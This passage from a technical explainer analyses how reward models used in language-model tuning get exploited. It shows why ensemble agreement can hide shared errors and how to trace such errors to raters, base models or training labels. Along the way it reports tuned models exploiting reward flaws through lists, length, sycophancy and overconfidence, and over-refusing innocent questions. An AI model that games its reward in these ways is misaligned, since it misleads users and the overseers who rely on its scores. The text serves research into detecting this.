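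They also tried subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score, so that optimization would avoid outputs on which the members disagreed. This suggests a second version of the test, in which the developer adds the penalty and checks whether the exploit disappears. If it does, the members disagreed about it, and if not, they probably shared it. The developer has to compare runs with and without the penalty at the same KL divergence, since a penalty that only slowed optimization would also reduce the exploit.

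Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses when they penalized ensemble disagreement. In reinforcement learning, this penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until they added a small KL penalty. All five reward models therefore probably shared some of the exploited error, even though no rater was biased.

### Why the ensemble that agrees most can be the most wrong

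A little algebra shows what disagreement can miss. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $q+e_j$ the score from member $j$, after the scores are on a common scale. Suppose there are $J$ members, each error has mean zero and variance $s^2$ across responses, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $r$. The ensemble's average score has the error $\bar e$, the mean of the $e_j$. Its variance adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

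$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{Js^2+J(J-1)rs^2}{J^2}=s^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,r\right)$$

Disagreement on a response is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The true quality $q$ is in every score, so it cancels, leaving

$$D=\frac1J\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2=\frac1J\sum_j e_j^2-\bar e^2$$

The first term on the right has an expected value of $s^2$ and the second of $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$. The expected disagreement is therefore

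$$\mathrm{E}[D]=s^2-\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r)$$

Expected disagreement and the variance of the average's error always sum to $s^2$. For a given amount of error per member, whatever doesn't appear as disagreement remains in the average. With five members and $s^2=1$, the formulas give:

| Average correlation $r$ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
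| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

At $r=0.9$, the members disagree a tenth as much as at $r=0$, so the ensemble looks much more certain, but the error variance of its average is more than four times as large. Adding members hardly reduces this variance, which is still 0.90 with 100 members at the same correlation.

The same formulas show why a rise in disagreement is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose disagreement is 0.08 on ordinary outputs and 0.24 on exploited ones. If the correlation stayed at 0.9 and each member's error variance tripled, the error variance of the average rose from 0.92 to 2.76. But if $s^2$ stayed at 1 and the correlation fell to 0.7, the error variance of the average fell to 0.76. The spread tripled either way. (Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can recover the error they share.)

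An error that is the same for every member on every pair, such as a constant bonus of 0.41 for flattery, shifts the average but doesn't change these variances, so it doesn't show up as disagreement.

### What the members have in common

Disagreement can reveal only errors that depend on something the members differ in.

| What differs between members | Errors that disagreement can reveal | Errors that all members may still share |
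|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Chance effects of the training run | Accidents of the label sample, rater bias, inherited bias |
| Sample of comparisons | Accidents of the label sample | Rater bias, inherited bias |
| Group of raters | Bias that one group has and another lacks | Bias common to the groups, inherited bias |
| Pretrained base model | Inherited bias that differs between bases | Rater bias, leanings common to the bases |

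The first row is easy to overlook, because varying the seed is the easiest way to build an ensemble. Suppose only 100 training pairs bear on the suspected feature, and the raters are indifferent to it but by chance chose the version with the feature 60 times. Every member that fits those pairs, whatever its seed, will add a reward of about 0.41 for the feature. The members will agree, although the whole 0.41 is estimation error that more labels would remove. So low spread in a seed ensemble doesn't rule out a shortage of data.

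Training the members on different samples of the comparisons exposes such accidents. One option is the bootstrap, which gives each member a random selection or weighting of the same dataset. Even then, the members can share some estimation error. With few labels, they may all keep the leanings of their common base model, and their disagreement would not show how much of that error more data would correct.

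Reshuffling labels from the same raters does not remove their bias. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries. The project's model learned just to copy each article's opening sentences, and the researchers attributed this to raters who, under time pressure, had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Reward models trained on different halves of those labels would probably all reward copying.

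As with *RLTHF*, the average across members can still reveal isolated labeling mistakes but not a consistent bias. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten reward models trained on the same comparisons in different orders. For some training pairs, the ten models on average preferred the response the rater had rejected, and the researchers suspected that those labels were wrong.

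### Splitting the data in half

The simplest ensemble that varies the data has two members, each trained on a separate half of the comparisons. The typical difference between their scores also gives a numerical estimate of sampling error. If 100 pairs bear on the feature and raters are about evenly split, the score difference learned from all of them has a standard error of 0.20. Each half has about 50 such pairs and a standard error of 0.28, so the two members' estimates will typically differ by about 0.40. Half of the typical difference is therefore the standard error for the full dataset. (One split gives only one difference, so the developer should repeat this with several random splits.)

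In an early experiment, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to optimized outputs. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned language models to raise the score from one of the reward models. They then scored the tuned models' outputs with the other reward model as well. They repeated this with language models and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

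Early in tuning, the reward model used for tuning and the one trained on the other half of the labels gave closely matching scores. In the highlighted experiment, tuning was fairly robust up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores than the other model. The gap is the part of the apparent improvement that depended on which half of the labels the reward model had seen, so it is evidence of estimation error. Larger reward models were more robust.

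The close agreement early on is weaker evidence that the gains were real, because both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers and both reward models had the same kind of pretraining. Bai and colleagues warned that the experiments were not conclusive because the two reward models could fail in the same ways.

They gave an example of a failure that a split might miss. One response to a question about how US presidential elections work was an admission of ignorance, and another was a confident explanation with subtle errors, including a total of 270 electors. (There are 538, and 270 is a majority.) Their reward models strongly preferred the confident response. Researchers had written it, so it was probably unlike the training data, but optimization can also lead a language model to outputs unlike the training data.

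### Training members on different groups of raters

The developer has to vary the raters to make disagreement sensitive to rater bias. Suppose ordinary users and trained reviewers label the same pairs under the same instructions. Users choose the flattering version 60% of the time and reviewers 50%. The developer trains four reward models on each group's labels. The developer matches each model trained on users' labels with one trained on reviewers' labels, using the same seed, base model and selection of pairs for both, so only the labels differ.

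| Labels from | Score added for flattery by the four members | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 0.52, 0.58, 0.54, 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Trained reviewers | 0.12, 0.18, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.16 |

In this invented result, the groups differ by 0.40, while members trained on the same group's labels differ by at most 0.08. The seed and the selection of pairs can't explain a gap that large. If all eight models had trained on users' labels, they would have agreed on about 0.56 and the bias would have stayed hidden. Pooling the labels would hide it too. The pooled preference for flattery would be 55%, a score difference of 0.20, with no sign that it came from two groups, as with the divided raters that Zhang and colleagues studied.

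The reviewers split evenly, so their preferences didn't cause the remaining 0.16 in their models. It could come from inherited bias, limited capacity or estimation error common to all the members. The test also doesn't show which group is right, and there will be no gap if the reviewers share the users' taste for flattery. One group may also be noisier, but noise would shrink its score differences on every feature, so a gap that appears for flattery but not on ordinary pairs is better evidence of bias.

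The groups need the same instructions because different instructions can produce strong disagreement even without bias or a shortage of data. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness in one dataset and harmfulness in another. Reward models trained mainly for one quality did much worse than chance on the other, because an evasive answer can be harmless but unhelpful.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a more recent case where one reward model exposed a fault in another. The researchers tuned language models for both helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, a public dataset, then scored the results with reward models not used in training. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, the language models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals positively, while a held-out one scored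 them negatively. This conflict didn't arise on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts where refusing was correct.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the raters, so the difference could also come from the base models or training data. Because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, a change of sign proves little by itself. A firmer check would compare each reward model's score for the refusal with its score for a normal answer about yogurt.

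### Whether disagreement predicts error

Even when estimation error is the main problem, ensemble disagreement may be a poor guide to where the error is. In 2022, Gleave and Irving tried active learning on reward models for summaries, the largest with about 1.3 billion parameters. Active learning selects the comparisons that seem most informative for people to label. At each step, their program drew 16 comparisons and picked one, for example the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, none of their selection methods had done significantly better than picking at random.

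To find out why, they trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and compared each ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. Disagreement was therefore a weak guide to error even though the labels had no bias relative to this reference.

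Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Later experiments that varied the pretraining seed support this. Gleave and Irving scored summaries from an existing dataset, so the correlation they measured between spread and error doesn't show how well spread would track error after optimization.

Reward models that share pretraining can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one copy of Gemma-2B-IT and differed only in their final layers, which together had 20,480 trainable parameters. Their scores still varied on responses from RewardBench. But those responses weren't optimized outputs either, and variation in scores is not evidence that the models misjudge most badly the responses they disagree on most.

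In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement during optimization. They tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model against the average score of three smaller reward models, each trained on a bootstrap sample of the same preference data. The task was grade-school math, where they could check the answers. They started from three versions of the language model that differed in how strictly earlier training had held them to the model's original behavior.

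| Strictness of earlier training | Average disagreement | Damage from reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Middle | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| High | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and damage rose together, but with only three conditions, chance alone would put them in the same order one time in six. Between the last two conditions, disagreement rose by only 3% while damage more than tripled. The damage measure adds up only the periods when the reward models' score, relative to its starting value, was ahead of actual accuracy, and the score was behind for most of the tuning. Sahoo and colleagues describe the correlation between disagreement and damage during tuning only as moderate, higher and highest. The result is consistent with disagreement being a warning sign, but is weak evidence for it.

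Afrin and Shihab's 2026 experiments are more useful on how much the members' errors overlap. From the variance formula, they calculate how many members with independent errors would give an equally accurate average:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}$$

One study tested a panel of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. On responses from two small language models, the panel was only as informative as about 1.5 models with independent errors. If the four models' error variances are equal, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The study measured these errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors the panel shares, so the true correlation may be lower.

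They also ran a pilot that used ensemble disagreement to choose training prompts. Across three training seeds, language models trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 higher on average than those trained on random prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether choosing prompts this way helps.

Afrin and Shihab propose a more direct check but did not run it. For each output, they would plot the ensemble's disagreement against its error according to an independent reference, such as an exact answer checker. If disagreement is a good warning sign, outputs with large errors should have high disagreement. The ensemble test would miss outputs with large errors and low disagreement.

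## Why reward models agree on errors their raters never made

When every member of an ensemble overrates the same feature, the error may come from the raters' labels or from something else the members share. The members often start from one pretrained model, or from several that learned from much the same text, and go through the same training recipe. Any of these can give every member the same error, even when the labels show no sign of it.

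### Twenty-five reward models from five pretrainings

Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so most ensembles vary only the later training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining as well in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of web text used for training. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each task.

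The reward models scored outputs on three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts and replies from an assistant, they learned from human comparisons. For news summaries, they learned from pairs of statements labeled by whether one follows from the other, so that they would reward summaries consistent with the article.

The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

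The reward models disagreed on optimized outputs. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its picks significantly lower than reward models from the same run did. Given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on the Reddit task also made the reward models agree less about how to rank responses, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak.

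The reward models for each task were all trained on the same labels, so the labels left much of the scoring of optimized outputs undetermined. Chance effects of pretraining helped determine those scores. An ensemble built on a single base model does not reveal that part of the error, because its members inherit the same effects.

Ensembles worked slightly better when their members differed in pretraining. On Reddit summaries, responses selected by the average of five such models beat the untuned model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when only the later training varied and 85.3% for a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated these responses with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons. When they instead used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made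 outputs worse. The larger T5 model apparently shared some of the errors of the reward models it was used to evaluate.

### A habit that the labels don't show

No ensemble stopped every exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the tuned models' outputs had drifted far from both the original outputs and the training data. They found five, and the ensemble of different pretrainings followed its members in all of them. Four appear here:

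| Habit | In the training comparisons | After tuning against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in assistant replies | About 8% of preferred and of rejected responses | Roughly 50% of replies |
| Longer Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Length doubled |
| Copying from the Reddit post | Preferred summaries copied slightly more | Overlap with the post doubled |
| Leaving numbers out of news summaries | No human comparisons | Numbers became much rarer |

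Length is an example of what people usually mean when they blame the raters. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, or something correlated with length, and optimization amplified that preference.

The labels show no such preference for lists. Suppose that 16% of the comparisons had a list on exactly one side and that raters chose the list 60% of the time. Lists would then appear in 9.6% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, a visible difference. A much weaker preference could be lost in rounding. If raters chose lists 52% of the time, the shares would be 8.3% and 7.7%, both of which round to 8%. But raising lists from 8% to 50% of replies multiplies their odds by 11.5. Under the $e^{\beta r}$ rule, a reward difference of $\ln(0.52/0.48)$, or 0.08, would do that only at a $\beta$ of about 30. Either the optimization was very strong or the reward models added something that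 the raters' choices don't explain.

The reward models may have rewarded lists themselves or something that tends to come with lists, such as covering more points, and only counterfactual pairs could separate the two. The five models were pretrained with the same architecture and source of web text, so a bias they all acquired there would survive in the ensemble. So would a chance pattern in the one set of labels they all used. The models didn't agree completely, however. Lists reached roughly 50% of outputs with three of the five models and a lower share with the other two, but including those two in the ensemble didn't bring its share below roughly 50%.

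The news summaries point to another cause, which is that the reward models measured only consistency. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so the models may have been correct about its consistency.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members agree because they extrapolate in the same way. If slightly longer summaries tend to win among the training examples, several models can learn that trend and extend it to summaries twice as long, where few examples can correct them. Ensembles tend to disagree about close calls near the training data, but earlier work found that they can be far too certain about inputs unlike anything in it, and optimization moves outputs towards such inputs.

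### What reward models carry over from pretraining

The "Love" and "Freedom" experiments by Christian and colleagues isolate the base model's contribution more cleanly. The researchers tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 prompts that asked for the best or worst thing in one word. One-word answers let them score every word of interest instead of relying on whatever a language model wrote. They took the words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

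As answers for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, whereas a reward model that simply gave higher scores to certain words would have ranked them highly in both cases. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

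The language models that these reward models were built on already showed the same split. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They then trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical settings, using two separate datasets, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. On the dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the bases narrowed over the first four copies as the Llama-based model moved towards communion words and the Gemma-based model towards agency words, but it stopped narrowing before it closed. In runs on the other dataset, training on more comparisons left a smaller gap. The choice of dataset made little difference.

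Reward models built on Qwen favored communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap with Llama didn't narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons and may have widened. The gap between Llama and Gemma also persisted in another group's reward models, described earlier, after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's training method may have been partly responsible.

Identical labels can't support two different rankings, so at least one model in each pair must have a ranking that the labels don't support. The gap doesn't show which one. It also doesn't show an exploit, because nobody has established whether "Love" or "Freedom" is the better answer. The trained models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Full training might remove more of the leaning.

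### How an inherited bias passes for something else

A simple model shows why inherited bias confuses the other tests. Suppose a base model's leaning counts for as much as 100 comparisons that favor a feature by 0.60, and that the real raters are indifferent to it. After $n$ comparisons that bear on the feature, the reward model's expected bonus is

$$0.60\times\frac{100}{100+n}$$

| Relevant comparisons | Expected bonus for the feature |
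|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.06 |

On a learning curve, this bonus looks like the result of too little preference data, because it falls towards zero as labels accumulate. In an ensemble, it looks like the result of rater bias, because the members agree. At 100 relevant comparisons, members that share the base model and the labels will all add a bonus close to 0.30. Even if each member is trained on a different sample of comparisons, their bonuses would typically vary by only about 0.10 around 0.30. A developer who ran both tests would get contradictory diagnoses, and neither would identify the base model as a cause.

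The learning-curve result is useful here, since more labels would shrink this bias. But if a bias persists as labels are added, as with Qwen, the learning curve would level off above zero and the ensemble would still agree, so both tests would seem to show that the raters were biased. If held-out raters split evenly on the counterfactual pairs, that could show the bias didn't come from the raters.

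### Why the scores alone can't reveal a common error

Could a cleverer analysis of the members' scores find the error they share? Afrin and Shihab prove that it can't, in their Proposition 4, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $e_j$ the error of member $j$, so that its score is $q+e_j$. Choose any function $h$ of the response, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every member's error:

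$$q'=q+h,\qquad e_j'=e_j-h$$

Then

$$q'+e_j'=(q+h)+(e_j-h)=q+e_j$$

Every score is the same as before, and so is anything calculated from the scores, including their average, spread and correlations. But the ensemble's average error has changed by $h$. The scores are therefore equally consistent with any shared error.

Take flattery. In one world, flattery adds nothing to quality and every reward model overrates it by 0.41. In another, flattery really is worth 0.41 and the reward models are right. Both worlds produce identical scores. (Afrin and Shihab define errors so that they average zero over the candidate responses, so $h$ must average zero too. If half the responses flatter, $h$ can be 0.205 for those and −0.205 for the rest, which leaves the same difference of 0.41.)

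The proof holds for any number of ensemble members, however they differ, so it still applies after adding members from other model families. Finding an error that all members share requires either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or an answer checker, or an assumption about what the errors look like. Anyone who infers rater bias from the members' agreement makes two such assumptions, that the shared score is wrong and that only the labels could have made it wrong.

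The shared error is also the part that optimization can exploit. Afrin and Shihab show that when best-of-N sampling uses an ensemble's average score, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$ on average, ignoring any constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt. If the errors are normally distributed, $v$ is the variance of the average score's error. With five members, each with an error variance of 1, and N = 16, the limit is 1.05 if their errors are independent and 2.26 if the correlation between them is 0.9.

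### How far different model families help

If reward models inherit different biases from different base models, an ensemble built on several base models should reveal some of those biases, as comparing Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models does. How many it reveals depends on how much the mistakes differ between models from different companies.

Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

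Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on errors more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for those connections. On the first leaderboard, the estimates imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer adds 2.2 points. A developer who builds an ensemble from the most accurate base models available may be choosing the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

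Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Among 130 models in five accuracy groups, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

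When nine language models judged the answers of 39 others, they favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. A developer who wants a model to check a reward model's exploit therefore can't assume that a model from another company is independent.

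Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of equally accurate but independent judges would have been right on about 94%.

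All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them. If the judges had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare. Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only about 2.0 independent judges on a set of preference comparisons from RewardBench, which is closer to what reward models do.

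Better ways of combining votes barely helped. The methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Afrin and Shihab got a similar result with five reward models on math problems, where none of the weighting rules they tested clearly beat a plain average. Going from one model to five raised the share of prompts on which the ensemble picked a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points, to only about 10%, although 37% of prompts had a correct answer among the 32 candidates.

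The questions themselves can cause some of the overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

### Five reward models and their biases

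Those studies mostly tested language models on questions with set answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models from three developers, built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model from Microsoft. Three of the five came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project and shared a training pipeline, so comparing them gives a rough test of the effect of changing the base model.

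To measure sycophancy, the researchers took questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the reward model favored the suggested answer. Ideally, it would do so every time the user is right and never otherwise.

| Reward model | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
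| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Harmful agreement rose by 7 points when the base changed from Qwen to Llama within the Skywork pipeline, and by 27.5 points when the developer changed but the base remained Llama 3.1 8B. The training data and recipe therefore seem to matter more for this bias than the base model's family. The comparison is rough because each reward model was tested on the questions it could answer, and changing the developer also changes the preference comparisons, labels and settings.

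All five agreed with wrong users at least some of the time. This might again be because raters everywhere reward agreement, but the tendency could also come from the base models, since language models in general tend to assign a higher probability to an answer once it has appeared in the prompt. The table can't separate these explanations.

All five reward models were also biased toward overconfidence. When two answers were equally wrong, every model scored the one stated directly above the one that began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models differed on length. On math problems, the DeBERTa model rewarded padded answers, while several of the newer models penalized them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected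 when they curated their data to remove a preference for length. In an ensemble, the five models would have disagreed about length and agreed about confidence, and neither result would have identified the cause.

### Changing the base and keeping the labels

The most direct way to check for inherited bias is to swap the base model. The developer trains reward models on two or more base models, using the same comparisons in the same order and several random seeds for each. The developer then puts the scores on a common scale and measures $\hat\Delta$ on the same counterfactual pairs.

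Suppose reward models trained from the original base model add 0.90 to the score for the suspected feature, those trained from another base add 0.50, and changing the random seed moves either figure by only about 0.05. Then the difference of about 0.40 comes mostly from the base. The difference alone doesn't show that 0.50 is correct, but if held-out raters' choices correspond to 0.41, the models trained from the second base match the raters' preference more closely. Repeating the swap with more comparisons shows whether the gap closes, and so whether collecting more labels could work instead of changing the base.

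Base models differ in ability as well as in leanings, and a stronger base may learn the labels better. The developer should therefore choose bases with similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. Identical training settings, which Christian and colleagues used, keep the comparison clean but may suit one base better than the other, so it is worth repeating the swap with settings tuned separately for each.

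If every base model gives about the same result, the developer has ruled out leanings that differ between the models. It is still a serious possibility that they share a leaning, because different model families make overlapping errors.

### Reading the base model's own probabilities

A cheaper check requires no training. If optimization multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then the reward that would turn one language model into another can be recovered from their probabilities. Apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt, it is

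$$\ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Christian and colleagues used this to ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw log ratio can be large even for words that both models would almost never produce. A nonsense word with a probability of one in a billion under the first model and one in a trillion under the second gets a log ratio of −6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The nonsense word's score is then practically zero, while a word that goes from 10% under the first model to 40% under the second scores 0.35.

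To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and confirmed that the weighted ratio recovered all ten. They then compared every available pair of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models below 405 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction from Gemma to Llama, and the difference generally grew with model size. A larger base model from the same family is therefore unlikely to remove this leaning.

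Whole responses need a different adjustment, because longer text nearly always has a lower probability. Fein and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its number of bytes, then subtracted the median of that value across other language models. The result measures how much more likely the response is under one model than under a typical other model. They used it to test whether reward models score particular language models' writing styles higher. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

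A developer could apply the same measure to counterfactual pairs. If the reward model's base model assigns an unusually high probability to the version with the feature, compared with other base models, and the reward model also overrates that version, inherited bias becomes more likely. This is only a clue, because reward model training may or may not turn the base model's higher probability for a text into a higher reward.

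### Training on balanced labels

The developer can also remove any information about the feature from the labels and see what preference for it the reward model still has. To do this, the developer takes a comparison in which raters preferred response A to response B for reasons unrelated to the feature, and writes versions of both responses with and without it. The reward model is then trained on two pairs, one in which A with the feature is preferred to B without it, and one in which A without the feature is preferred to B with it. The preferred response has the feature in exactly half of the resulting pairs, and its other qualities are the same in both halves.

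If the reward model scores A above B by $d$ for its other qualities and adds a bonus $f$ for the feature, its training loss on the two pairs is

$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(d+f)}\right)+\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(d-f)}\right)$$

Swapping $f$ for $-f$ leaves this unchanged, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so its lowest point is at $f=0$. Training on these labels therefore drives the bonus to zero, whatever the original raters thought of the feature. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for their repair push the bonus below zero, because the response with the feature always lost.

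The developer should start again from the base model, because a reward model already trained on the original labels may keep what it learned from them. The new training set should contain only balanced pairs and ordinary pairs in which neither response has the feature. Saving copies during training helps, as it did for Christian and colleagues. If the bonus for the feature is large in the early copies and then shrinks, it came from the base model and the new labels are reducing it. If it never shrinks, labels of this kind may be unable to remove it, or the model may lack the capacity to separate the feature from something it should reward. If the bonus never appears, the original comparisons probably taught it, either through the raters' preferences or through chance in which pairs contained the feature.

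The method works only if the feature rarely changes which response is better. That assumption is reasonable for triple spaces or a little flattery. It fails for invented details, because adding falsehoods to the more accurate response may make it the worse one. For features like invented details, the developer would have to rely on the base swap.

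## Tracing the exploit back to particular training labels

Training on balanced labels can suggest that the original comparisons taught an exploit, but it can't show which ones did. The most direct way to find out is to search the training data for comparisons that might have taught it, remove or correct their labels, and retrain the reward model to see whether the exploit goes away.

### Counting the feature in the training data

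The developer can start by counting how often the feature appears in preferred and in rejected responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports these counts for a public mixture of 700,000 comparisons. It also tests a reward model trained on that mixture, using 200 counterfactual pairs for each feature.

| Feature | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Reward model's exploit rate |
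|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model favored exactly the four features that were more common in preferred responses. It favored bold text and lists most, and these had the largest relative imbalances. We would expect this if it had learned these preferences from the labels.

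Raw counts can mislead, because features often occur together. Preferred responses in this mixture were also longer, at 167 words on average compared with 140. Suppose 1,000 comparisons have a list on one side only, and raters chose the list 62% of the time. In 800 of them the response with the list is also much longer, and raters chose it 65% of the time. In the other 200 the responses are equally long, and raters chose the list 50% of the time. The labels then show a preference for length, or for something that longer responses contain, and no preference for lists. (With only 200 comparisons, the margin of error on that 50% is about 7 points.)

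To control for several features at once, the developer can fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the raters' choices, with measured features in place of a reward model's scores:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_1x_{\text{list}}+b_2x_{\text{length}}+\cdots$$

Here $p$ is the probability that raters choose the first response, and each $x$ is the first response's value for a feature minus the second's. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates how much a list affects raters' choices when the other measured features are equal, but it can also reflect unmeasured qualities. A positive $b_1$ therefore shows that the labels could have taught the exploit, but not that the raters were biased.

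The labels may still be the source of an exploit when the exploited feature appears about equally often in preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, found that lists were about equally common in both, yet tuning made the model use them far more often.

### How few labels it takes

A small number of faulty labels can also be enough to create an exploit. Zhang and colleagues took comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by GPT-4, and deleted every one that contained bold text or a list. They then added counterfactual pairs in which the formatted version always won, and trained reward models built on Llama 3 8B.

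| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Exploit rate for bold, after adding bold pairs | Exploit rate for lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
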